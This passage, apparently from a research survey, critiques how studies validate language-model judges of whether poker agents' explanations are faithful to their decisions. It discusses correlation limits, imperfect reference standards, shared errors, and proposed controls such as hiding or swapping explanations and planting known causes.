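That contradicts the agreement the paper reports. A positive quadratic κ cannot exceed the Pearson correlation between the same scores, because κ also penalizes differences in average and spread. By a common convention, "moderate" agreement starts at a κ of about 0.4, so pairs of judges at that level must have a correlation of at least about 0.4. If that were typical, averaging the judges' scores would raise the correlation with the checker to about 0.50.

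Other panels of language-model judges overlap to a similar degree. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 within their panels of open-weight judges, using yes-or-no indicators rather than the scores themselves. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models tended to make mistakes on the same items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Kohli uses the fraction under the square root above to express this as a number of independent judges:

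*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

By this measure, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The six judges in *TriEx* would have to be equivalent to 4.9 independent judges to produce a correlation of 0.78. Two of them, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Maverick, were also on Kohli's panel. Errors on a different task may not be as closely related as scores for poker explanations, but there is no evidence in these results that the judges would be nearly independent.

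The problem is worse in the figures for separate betting rounds. On the flop, the six judges' average correlation with the checker is 0.22. Even if the judges' scores were unrelated to one another, averaging them could raise the correlation only to 0.22 × √6, or about 0.55, but the paper reports 0.67 for the averaged score. The corresponding limits are 0.55 on the turn and 0.49 on the river, where the paper reports 0.69 and 0.72. To reach the reported values, a high score from one judge would have to predict low scores from the others.

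Technical details are unlikely to explain the gap. The formula is exact if researchers average the judges' ranks without re-ranking the results. Re-ranking would change the figure somewhat, but not from 0.5 to 0.78. Giving the better judges more weight would not help much either. If every pair of judges has a correlation of 0.5, even the best possible weights produce a correlation of only 0.48 with the checker.

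It is also unclear whether the higher figure involves averaging across judges. Its row is labelled "All LLMs", which the caption uses for the agents whose decisions the researchers audited. The average scores for individual agents on the river include 2.833, 2.750, 2.222 and 3.375, which match the simple fractions 17/6, 11/4, 20/9 and 27/8. Averages like these would often occur if each of a few dozen decisions received one whole-number score, and less often if the scores of six judges were combined. This is only a hint that the figures came from a single judge, but if they did, averaging could not have raised the correlation.

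### One checker or two

A simpler explanation is that the two sets of results used different checkers. The section of *TriEx* on the agents' explanations describes a checker that penalizes contradictions and missing claims, while the section on the judges describes one based only on executed decisions.

A judge would probably agree more with a program that reads the explanation than with one that grades only the move. The judge's prompt and the program that reads the explanation both treat missing statements and contradictions as faults, so they would mark down many of the same explanations. If so, 0.78 measures agreement on whether an explanation is complete and fits the labels, while 0.29 to 0.39 measures agreement between explanation scores and a grade for the poker decision. The program that reads the explanation must also take some account of the action, since it flagged every high-risk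 action.

The paper contains another sign that the researchers used more than one checker. An appendix reports the judges' correlations with the stricter version, which adds limits on the size of raises, and the text describes these correlations as "uniformly lower" than those in the main results. However, all six match the main table to four decimal places, in both the preprint and the conference version. Either one of the tables or the comparison in the text must therefore be wrong. If the main table should have contained higher values for a more lenient checker, those values are missing from the paper.

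Wang and colleagues link to a code repository, and the scripts behind the two tables would show which checker each table used. Without that information, 0.78 can't reliably be quoted as the agreement between judges and a pot-odds checker. The individual correlations are a better guide to that agreement, although it is also unclear whether they come from the ordinary checker or the stricter one.

### Judging beliefs about opponents

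The study also tested judges on a task with a much clearer reference. After each hand, the agents updated a profile of every opponent, rating five traits, including aggressiveness and risk tolerance, from 0 to 1. The system let each rating change by at most 0.05 per hand. The researchers could compare these ratings with how the opponents actually played.

The agents judged the five scripted players reasonably well. Their rankings by aggressiveness had average rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.83 with the true order. For risk tolerance, the range was wider, from 0.50 to 0.92. Wang and colleagues conclude that models interpret visible behavior similarly but differ in what they classify as risky.

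The evidence linking individual traits to betting statistics is weaker than it looks. For each trait and model, the study reports only the candidate statistic with the strongest correlation. With five opponents, some statistic will often match well by chance. The published *p*-value of 0.037 for a correlation of 0.9 comes from an approximation that does not suit such small samples. Counting all 120 possible orders of five opponents gives 0.083. Some of the chosen statistics also make little sense together. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated opponents as more likely to reach a showdown the more often they folded, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did the reverse.

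Each judge then assessed the agent's beliefs about several opponents at once, using the agent's ratings and the statistics from the game log. It decided whether the agent had ranked each opponent too high, too low or about right, and gave a score from 0 to 1 for how well the profile matched the statistics. The researchers compared this score with the size of the actual ranking errors. The table shows the results for statistics covering five hands.

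| Judge | Correct direction | Rank correlation of score with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.9% | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.8% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97.8% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.3% | 0.42 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 99.2% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 0.12 |

The high accuracy on direction is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge can work out the answer by sorting two short lists of numbers given in the prompt. Suppose an agent rates three opponents' aggressiveness at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the log shows that they raised 10%, 30% and 20% of the time. The agent rated the first opponent most aggressive, but that opponent raised least often, so the agent overestimated them. The other two each rank one place higher by how often they raised than by the agent's ratings, so the agent underestimated them. An appendix describes the task as auditing how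 agents used their beliefs, but the printed prompt includes none of the agents' decisions. The researchers tested how beliefs affect play in a separate experiment, by changing the ratings.

The scores from 0 to 1 vary much more. Wang and colleagues attribute this to calibration, meaning that judges use the scale differently, and conclude that rankings are consistent across judges while absolute scores are not. But calibration doesn't affect a rank correlation. A judge that scored every profile harshly would still get a correlation of 1 if it put the profiles in the right order. Qwen3-32B's correlation of 0.12 means that it barely gave higher scores to more accurate profiles, so it failed at ranking, the kind of judgment Wang and colleagues recommend relying on.

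Statistics covering more hands helped only some of the judges. With 10 hands, the correlation for DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0.42 to 0.64. With 15 hands, the correlation fell to 0.07 for Qwen3-32B and 0.24 for Grok 3 Mini, although both still got the direction right at least 94% of the time.

The judges' order on the belief test also tends to reverse their order on explanations, with a rank correlation of −0.54 across all six judges. Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3-32B matched the poker checker best but came last on the belief test. The belief test has the firmer reference, since the size of a ranking error follows directly from the numbers in the prompt. Researchers who chose a judge by its agreement with the poker checker would have picked one of the two least able to tell how wrong a set of beliefs was.

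## What agreement between a judge and a checker can prove

A high correlation between a judge and a checker shows that they put decisions in a similar order. To conclude that the judge recognizes faithful explanations, and to rely on it outside the game, a researcher also has to accept five premises:

1. The checker measures something tied to faithfulness.
2. The checker measures it accurately.
3. The judge and the checker err independently.
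4. The judge agrees with the checker because it read the explanations.
5. A judge that is valid in the game is valid elsewhere.

The fourth premise causes the most trouble, because a checker that sees only the game state and the action cannot test it.

Medical researchers face similar problems when they compare a new test with an imperfect one. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth, examines whether a reference measures the right thing, how accurate it is, and whether it is independent of the data under test. Suppose an AI system and dentists mark dark areas on the same X-ray. The dentists' marks are a fair reference for finding dark areas but a poor one for finding disease, because a misleading image can lead both to the same mistake. A three-dimensional scan that experts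 read separately avoids that problem, but it still detects only 89% to 91% of the disease that tissue samples confirm.

### Good play as a stand-in for faithfulness

A pot-odds checker grades whether a call was correct, but an agent can explain a bad call faithfully. The best argument for the checker is that it might still work as a proxy for faithfulness if agents that decide badly also tend to explain themselves unfaithfully.

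Human labels offer some support for this. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, experts labeled the reasoning behind 1,183 answers to questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology:

| Answer | Labeled faithful | Labeled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 |

The experts labeled 52% of the explanations for wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% for right answers. But knowing whether an answer is right helps little in judging a single explanation. Counting explanations as faithful when the answer is right and unfaithful when it is wrong matches 68% of the experts' labels, while counting every explanation as faithful matches 67%. The experts may also have been quicker to find fault with an explanation when they knew the answer was wrong, which could account for some of the difference.

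Nobody has published a comparable table for poker. It would require decisions whose causes the researchers know, sorted by whether each decision passed the check. Until someone produces one, we can only guess how strongly good play is linked to faithful explanation in poker.

### Random errors lower agreement

Even if the judge's scores correlate strongly with the checker's, the checker can still grade decisions wrongly, because pot odds ignore later bets and the equity estimate may assume the wrong cards. One could argue that the checker's errors usually lower the measured agreement, so the judge must be better than the correlation suggests.

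For random errors, this reply is right. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for them in 1904. The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of their variance that does not come from random error. If *R*<sub>J</sub> is the judge's reliability and *R*<sub>C</sub> is the checker's, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*<sub>J</sub> × *R*<sub>C</sub>).

Dividing the observed correlation between the judge and the checker by the square root of the product of their reliabilities recovers the true correlation. For example, if the judge's reliability is 0.7 and the checker's is 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.35 becomes 0.35 / √0.63, or about 0.44. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the result behind this correction on the assumption that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other. Collecting more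 decisions does not remove the gap between the observed and true correlations, because each new decision also has errors.

The correction helps less with a rule-based checker. A program with a fixed random seed gives the same score every time, so the usual method of repeating the measurement gives it a reliability of 1. The formula does not account for the program's systematic errors, such as assuming that opponents hold random cards, because they also repeat every time.

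The judge's reliability is also easy to get wrong. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard reliability statistic that requires no answer key was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for error-free marks, so it mostly reflected the set of answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing the mix of answers moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68. Someone who used 0.52 as the judge's reliability to correct a correlation of 0.35 would raise it to about 0.48, even if the judge had made no mistakes.

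A corrected correlation also describes a hypothetical judge whose scores have no noise. Schumacker points out in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction does not improve the measurements. It can help show whether a low correlation comes from noise or from a real lack of connection, but anyone who uses the judge still gets its noisy scores.

The effect of an imperfect reference is easier to see with yes-or-no verdicts. *Sensitivity* is the share of unfaithful explanations that a judge or checker flags, and *specificity* is the share of faithful ones that it passes. Suppose 30% of 2,000 explanations are unfaithful. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the checker has 0.60 and 0.95, and their errors are independent.

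| Verdicts | Unfaithful explanations | Faithful explanations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 288 | 7 | 295 |
| Only the checker flags | 72 | 63 | 135 |
| Only the judge flags | 192 | 133 | 325 |
| Neither flags | 48 | 1,197 | 1,245 |

A researcher who treats the checker as the truth sees only the last column. The checker flags 430 explanations and the judge agrees on 295 of them, which gives an apparent sensitivity of 0.69. The checker passes 1,570 and the judge agrees on 1,245, which gives an apparent specificity of 0.79. Both figures are about 0.11 too low. Only the judge flags the other 325 explanations that the checker passes. The researcher counts all of them as false alarms, but 192 are unfaithful explanations that the checker missed.

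The apparent figures also change with the share of unfaithful explanations, even when the judge and checker stay exactly the same:

| Share of explanations that are unfaithful | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.69 |

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports a more extreme case, in which a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 could have a correlation close to zero with an imperfect reference when the groups are of very unequal size. So a judge may agree with the checker more closely before the flop than after it because the mix of explanations differs, even if the judge is equally good at both.

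### Errors that the judge and the checker share

All of these corrections require independent errors. In *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a study of blood tests for cattle, independence means that among animals with the same disease status, one test's result does not help predict the other's. For explanations, it would mean that among unfaithful ones, the judge is no more likely to flag those the checker flags than those the checker misses.

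It is hard to believe that the judge and the checker make independent errors when they use many of the same numbers, as they do in the *TriEx* poker study. Both may then approve the same losing call or mark down the same honest bluff. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two general reasons why independence fails: tests often work in similar ways, and some cases are harder than others for every test. For example, any judge or program that reads the text can easily catch a glaring contradiction in an explanation.

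Shared errors raise apparent agreement. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test catches half of the infections and never gives a false alarm. If the two tests' errors are independent, a new test that catches 80% of infections appears to catch 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test appears to catch 96%.

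The same thing happens in the poker example. The judge's true sensitivity and specificity are 0.80 and 0.90 in every row below. The correlation is between the judge's and the checker's verdicts, taken separately within the unfaithful and the faithful explanations. The last column assumes the researcher knows the checker's exact error rates and corrects for them as if the judge's and the checker's errors were independent.

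| Correlation between verdicts | Apparent sensitivity and specificity | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 and 0.79 | 0.80 and 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 and 0.82 | 0.93 and 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 and 0.85 | 1.05 and 1.01 |

At 0.4 the corrected values exceed 1, so the researcher would at least notice something is wrong. At 0.2 they look excellent, even though the judge misses one unfaithful explanation in five. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that every correction method it tested performed poorly when errors were dependent.

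A researcher who does not know the checker's error rates can use a method that Hui and Walter published in 1980 in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*. It estimates the error rates of two tests when neither is a known standard. The method applies both tests to the same people in two populations with different disease rates. The results in each population fall into four groups (both tests positive, only the first, only the second, or neither), which give three independent proportions. Two populations therefore give six proportions, enough to estimate the six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates. With three tests, one population is enough, according to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*.

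Poker decisions before and after the flop might serve as the two populations, if unfaithful explanations are more common in one. But the method also requires the tests' errors to be independent and each test's error rates to be the same in both populations, and an equity estimate based on random cards probably gets less accurate as the betting continues.

Even if the assumptions held, Hui and Walter's method would estimate error rates relative to whatever hidden yes-or-no property best explains the pattern of verdicts, without identifying that property. If the judge and the checker both respond to bad calls, the method will estimate how well each detects bad calls, and a researcher could easily misreport the result as accuracy on faithfulness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies a related model to panels of language-model judges and avoids this mistake by describing the hidden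 quantity as a preference the judges share.

### A judge that ignores the explanation

Even if the checker were perfectly accurate and shared no errors with the judge, it would give every explanation of a given move the same score if its only inputs were the state *s* and the action *a*. Its score would be a function *C*(*s*, *a*), which does not depend on the explanation *e*.

In a small example, four moves each have two explanations, one honest and one invented, and the checker scores each move from 1 to 5. The first judge ignores the text and calculates its score from the pot odds. The second scores only honesty, which it always identifies correctly. The third uses both pot odds and honesty. Each cell in the table gives the score for the honest explanation, then the score for the invented one.

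| Move | Checker | Judge that ignores the text | Judge that detects honesty | Judge that does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a hopeless hand | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Call at a good price | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Call with the flush draw | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Call a huge bet with nothing | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Rank correlation with the checker | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
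| Pairs in which the honest explanation scores higher | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A researcher who chose between these judges by their correlation with the checker would pick the one that agrees with it perfectly, but that judge ignores the explanations and so cannot tell whether they are faithful. The judge that detects honesty without fail does not agree with the checker at all.

The judge that does both has a correlation of 0.58. If it swapped its two scores for every move, so that it always preferred the invented explanation, the correlation would still be 0.58. The checker gives both explanations of a move the same score, so swapping the judge's scores does not change the correlation. A correlation with this kind of checker therefore cannot show whether a judge prefers honest explanations or invented ones.

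The general result is simple. Let *J* be the judge's score and *M*(*s*, *a*) its average score over all explanations of a move. The rest of *J*, which varies between explanations of the same move, averages zero for each move and so has no covariance with *C*. This gives

corr(*J*, *C*) = corr(*M*, *C*) × √(Var(*M*) / Var(*J*)).

The same equation holds for ranks. The square root is 1 when the judge gives every explanation of a move the same score, and it falls as those scores diverge. If half of the variance in a judge's scores is between explanations of the same move, its correlation with the checker cannot exceed 0.71, whether that variance reflects good judgment or noise.

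The best objection to the example is that it spreads honest and invented explanations evenly across the moves, while in real games the explanations of bad calls may more often be invented. A judge that reads well would then agree with the checker to some extent. But a judge that ignores the text would also agree, probably more closely, and it would mark down every honest account of a bad call. Researchers need those accounts most to find out why an agent makes mistakes.

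The text of an explanation may not determine its score, even though judges are told to score the explanation and often have to quote from it. A judge can settle on a score from the pot odds and then choose a sentence to quote. Researchers can test directly whether the score depends on the text.

### Three controls

The simplest control is to hide the explanation and have the judge score the same decisions again. If the correlation with the checker stays at 0.35, reading the explanations added nothing to the agreement. If it rises, the text drew the judge away from the checker, which may have been correct. If it falls, the text increased the agreement, although perhaps only because it repeated facts about the hand.

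The *TriEx* instructions cap the score of an explanation that omits hand strength, so deleting the explanation would lower the scores automatically. A researcher could instead give every decision the same neutral explanation, or ask the judge to predict the score before it sees the explanation.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports this kind of test for judges that normally check text against a source document. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the document scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775, so having the document helped. In another test, judges without the document improved from 0.645 to 0.790 when the question was hidden too, contrary to the prediction that they would get worse. The effect of hiding an input therefore has to be measured.

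A second control swaps explanations between decisions with the same cards, prices and action. Suppose two agents call with the flush draw. One writes that the opponent bluffs often, and the judge gives it 4. The other writes that it feels like gambling, and the judge gives it 2. After the swap, the scores should follow the explanations. If they stay with the original decisions, the judge is ignoring what the agents wrote. The checker's scores do not change in either case.

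Swapping explanations between two agents' records shows that the judge responds to the text, but not that it recognizes faithfulness. If the records are otherwise identical, the swapped explanation is just as believable in its new place, and a judge that sees only the record cannot tell that it came from another agent. If the records differ, for instance because only one agent's notes describe a frequent bluffer, the judge may spot a mismatch, but this shows only that it can find an inconsistency in the record.

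The third control is to compare the judge's scores within matched decisions, where the checker's score is constant. The checker cannot be the reference here, so the researcher has to know from another source which explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, arranged this by changing what two copies of a language model believed, so that both gave the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both copies said no, one because it believed Berlin was the capital and the other because it believed London was. Each copy's explanation is faithful to that copy and unfaithful to the other.

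Zaman and Srivastava then measured how often faithfulness tests gave the right explanation the higher score. They evaluated seven tests on four kinds of task, and all of them often failed to beat random choice. Tests with graded scores did better than tests with yes-or-no verdicts. The tests could also run the model whose explanation they were scoring, which a judge that reads a log cannot do.

In poker, a researcher could tell one agent that its opponent bluffs often and tell another to take gambles, then keep the hands in which both make the same call. The judge would need some evidence of the difference, such as each agent's instructions or its behavior in other hands. Otherwise the judge's task would be impossible, as in the swap. About 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge that picks the faithful explanation 60% of the time from one that guesses.

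A judge's scores also vary when it scores the same explanation again, so each explanation needs several scores before a difference within a pair means anything. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) averages two separate scores for each answer and tests whether the answer with the higher average also wins when the judge compares the two directly. This further check suits matched pairs. A judge that fails it is not measuring anything stable, although one that passes could still be consistently wrong.

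A checker that reads the explanation can give different scores to two explanations of the same call. But its rules may still score an invented explanation above an honest one that misreads a card, and a judge that makes the same mistake will agree with the checker.

### Human labels

An alternative is to compare the judge with people, which works well when the target is human opinion, such as whether readers find an answer correct or helpful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures a judge's sensitivity and specificity on a sample that people have also graded, treating the human grades as the truth, and uses these measurements to correct the judge's results.

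Faithfulness is harder because people cannot see the agent's reasons either. *FaithCoT-Bench* relies on visible signs of unfaithfulness instead. Two experts labeled each explanation separately, discussed the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they could not settle. Their final agreement, a Cohen's κ of 0.81 to 0.97, is high partly because they discussed difficult cases and discarded unresolved ones. It shows that two people can learn to apply the same criteria, but not that the criteria identify unfaithful explanations.

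Some of the criteria measure something other than faithfulness. About 58% of the explanations labeled unfaithful had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps, and the most common single sign was a skipped step. An honest explanation could receive this label if the model reasoned badly or left out a step for brevity.

These labels also favor language-model judges over other methods, because the experts made them by reading the same text the judges read. Judges that assessed the whole explanation had F1 scores between 0.42 and 0.79 against the human labels, and usually did better than tests that altered the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. But such a test could be right about the model and still score lower because it disagreed with the experts. The judges' scores were mostly lower on explanations from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on those from two smaller open models,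 which may mean that unfaithfulness is harder to detect in better-written explanations, either for the judges or for the experts.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when researchers calibrate a judge on imperfect human labels, they measure only its agreement with the annotator. They can correct for the annotator's errors if they know the annotator's error rates and the judge's errors are independent of the annotator's, but nobody knows those rates for faithfulness.

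People may also disagree for good reasons. An explanation that mentions one of two important causes could count as partly faithful, and forcing each annotator to choose yes or no hides this. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that validating judges against a single forced label can lead researchers to pick a judge that performs up to 34% worse than the best one available.

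Human labels have firmer support when people can compare an explanation with a measurement of the agent. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) used small neural networks as agents in two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. A program estimated how much each input, such as the craft's speed, had contributed to an action. People then scored language-model explanations on their logic and on how well they matched these estimates. A judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. The estimates are imperfect and cover only the influence of the inputs, but unlike pot odds, they concern how the agent chose its action.

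### Panels of judges and planted errors

Agreement among several judges is cheaper than human labels, but it is weak evidence because the judges make many of the same mistakes. On 1,000 items from one language-understanding test, Kohli found 51 that all nine judges got wrong, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with over 99.9% for independent judges of the same quality. Weighting the better judges more heavily recovered little of the lost accuracy. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked labels that other models had produced, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels.

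Planted errors are a much better reference because the researchers know where they put them. In part of their study, Mittal and Arike replaced one step of a sound mathematical solution with a plausible step that did not follow. When three judges saw only that step and the ones before it, they caught 83% to 95% of the errors but also rejected 10% to 30% of the original, correct steps. When they saw the whole solution, they reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions and in 40% to 55% of the correct ones, and they identified the altered step only 56% to 68% of the time. Testing only altered solutions would have missed the false alarms and made the judges look far better than they were.

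The equivalent in poker would be to change a stated 19.6% to 29.6%, or reverse the reason for a call, and see whether the judge lowers its score. This tests whether the judge detects false or illogical statements, but not whether it can detect when a true and logical explanation had nothing to do with the move.

Testing whether a judge can recognize a faithful explanation requires researchers to plant a cause. Hao and colleagues used a judge to sort models' explanations into those that disclosed the planted cause, those that gave a different reason and those that avoided the question. Their judge received the planted cause along with the explanation, so it only had to compare two texts. A judge that audits ordinary games doesn't have that information. To test one fairly, researchers would have to withhold the planted cause from the judge and use it only to mark the judge's answers.

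### From the game to other settings

Researchers use games partly because they hope the results will apply to agents that negotiate, write code or browse the web, where no program can compute the right answer. The usual approach is to measure a judge's error rates once and then use them everywhere. Suppose that a judge flags a share *p* of explanations in a new setting, and that its sensitivity and specificity in the game were *S* and *T*. The standard estimate of the share that is really unfaithful is

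(*p* + *T* − 1) / (*S* + *T* − 1).

A judge might have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in poker, but a sensitivity of only 0.50 in negotiations, with the same specificity. If 30% of the explanations in negotiations are unfaithful, the judge will flag 22% of them. Applying the formula with the poker values gives an estimate of 17%, little more than half the true rate.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show that this can happen even between agents doing the same task, because different agents produce different records. They cite an analysis in which three judges of web-browsing agents recognized 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the runs, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that succeeds in long runs would therefore look worse than one that succeeds in short runs, though Ameur and colleagues caution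 that length may not be the only cause.

The error can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered 73.8% and 73.5% of mathematics questions correctly. When the researchers assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models, Gemma 3 appeared to trail by 8.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated gap shrank to 3.7 points and the interval included zero.

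Even if game-based tests cannot certify good judges, they could rule out bad ones, provided that a judge that fails in a game with known rules is unlikely to succeed where the facts are less clear. That assumption is plausible for basic abilities, such as comparing a stated number with a logged one, but less convincing for rankings of judges, which can change between closely related tasks. In Mittal and Arike's study, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most planted errors when it saw only the steps up to the altered one, but it was the least accurate at finding them in a whole solution. The ranking of the *TriEx* judges also changed between scoring explanations and assessing beliefs about opponents.

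Ameur and colleagues recommend checking the judge again in each new setting. Researchers sample cases at random with known probabilities, have experts label them, and use the differences between the experts' and the judge's labels to correct the overall result. In a simulation with four agents, the fixed correction never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, and its estimate for one agent was off by almost 25 percentage points on average. Correcting with random samples kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent. In a separate, more varied test, labeling 12% of the cases kept the typical error at about 2 points.

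When there are no expert labels, Ameur and colleagues suggest reporting a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. If three judges make independent errors, a researcher can determine their error rates from the verdicts alone, but two judges are generally not enough. If the judges' errors may be related, the width of the range depends on how strongly they are related. The researcher can't learn this from the verdicts and has to use outside evidence to set a limit on it.

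Random audits work when an expert can tell whether an agent completed its task. An expert cannot tell whether an explanation of a negotiation is faithful by reading it, so an audit of faithfulness would only bring the judge closer to expert opinion. Researchers could instead plant known causes in the new setting and test whether the judge recognizes explanations that omit them. The measured error rates would apply to causes like the planted ones, but the judge might do better or worse on causes that arise naturally.

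## Whether the decision follows from the stated reasoning

Most game logs contain no planted causes, so researchers often check only whether the parts of an agent's answer are consistent with one another and with its move. This check can reveal explanations that contradict the move, but it cannot show that the stated reasons produced it. When the agent answers in a fixed format, a program can run the check without a judge.

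Suppose the agent with the flush draw states that its equity is 0.196, that the pot odds are 0.25, and that it should fold when equity is below the pot odds. It then states a decision to call, and calls. Yufeng Wang separates the step from reasoning to conclusion from the step from conclusion to move. Only the first fails here, because the stated rule and numbers imply folding, while the move matches the stated decision. A single consistency score would not show which step failed.

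Researchers often call such failures a *knowing-doing gap*, but they use the term in several ways, and evidence for one kind of gap is not evidence for the others. In the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it means that a model can write out a correct method but makes mistakes when carrying it out. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, the poker study by Lin, Dai and colleagues, it means that the reasoning points to one action and the agent takes another. Other researchers compare the action with information they decode from the model's internal activity, and this information may never appear in the model's explanation.

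### Scoring poker reasoning with a judge

Lin, Dai and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, had GPT-4.1-mini score explanations from five models on three points:

- *Heuristic reasoning* is high when the explanation relies on principles such as pot odds, and low when it relies on hunches such as "I feel strong".
- *Factual alignment* is high when the statements about the hand are true.
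- *Action-reasoning consistency* is high when the reasoning implies the action the model took.

Each score runs from 0 to 2. The table gives the averages for limit hold'em, in which the size of each bet is fixed.

| Model | Heuristic reasoning | Factual alignment | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.52 | 1.85 |
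| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.95 | 1.61 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.88 |

For heuristic reasoning and factual alignment, the judge also receives figures from outside tools, including the chance of winning, so the factual score partly depends on comparing the text with a program's numbers. For consistency, the judge receives only the hand, the reasoning and the action. When the reasoning states a conclusion, the judge can check consistency without knowing what good poker is. Otherwise, it has to decide which action the reasons favor, and its own view of poker can affect the answer.

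The heuristic score is weak evidence of faithfulness. An agent that plays on a hunch will score 0 if it admits this, but may score 2 if it writes about pot odds instead.

Consistency was the highest of the three scores for every model, although Lin, Dai and colleagues present the knowing-doing gap as one of three main flaws. Qwen2.5-3B got most of its facts wrong but still usually acted as its reasoning implied. Each model had 20 explanations, so o4-mini's average of 1.88 means the judge deducted about 2.4 points in total. One flat contradiction or two minor mismatches would account for most of that. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the share of mismatched decisions, but the appendix does not give it.

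The published examples are also confusing. Lin, Dai and colleagues describe a hand in which Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that folding was best and then raised. But in the output they print, the model calls its ten and two of different suits a "suited connector" (two cards of the same suit and neighboring ranks), concludes that raising is optimal, and raises. The model misdescribes its cards, but its action follows from its reasoning. GPT-4o's action does contradict its reasoning in the hand with the king and ten, where it concluded that calling was best and then folded, but the paper presents that hand as an example of the other two flaws.

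### A validation set without bad explanations

To validate the judge, Lin, Dai and colleagues had it score 20 explanations written in a professional style. The judge gave all 20 full marks, which they describe as strong agreement with human judgment. They write in the main text that they curated these explanations manually, and in an appendix that they used GPT-5.

All 20 explanations were meant to be good, so a judge that gave full marks to everything would also have passed. The result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4.1-mini notices bad explanations. It also isn't strong evidence that the judge recognizes good ones, because a judge that wrongly marked down one good explanation in ten would still give all 20 full marks about 12% of the time.

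Lin, Dai and colleagues also collected a small pilot set of good, medium and poor explanations and assigned the score each should receive. They revised the judge's instructions until the judge reproduced those scores. This is a sensible way to write instructions, but the matching scores do not measure how well the instructions work, because the researchers revised them to get that match. The paper reports no results on new examples of poor reasoning.

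GPT-5 also scored the explanations from the researchers' best system, with averages of 1.94, 1.89 and 1.90, compared with 1.93, 1.92 and 1.94 from GPT-4.1-mini. Averages this close to the maximum leave little room for disagreement, and they do not show that the two judges marked down the same explanations.

A better test would need little extra work. The researchers could take their 20 good explanations, change the final action in half of them from "call" to "fold" or from "fold" to "call", and count how many of the altered explanations the judge rejects.

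### What training on a solver's values changed

Lin, Dai and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-7B to play and explain better. One method used a solver to reward each action. The reward was the action's cumulative regret minus the average for all available actions, divided by their standard deviation. Another first trained the model to imitate about 5,000 solver decisions with written explanations, then rewarded it either for winning or according to the solver. The final system, ToolPoker, consults a solver during the hand and receives a recommended action and figures such as equity.

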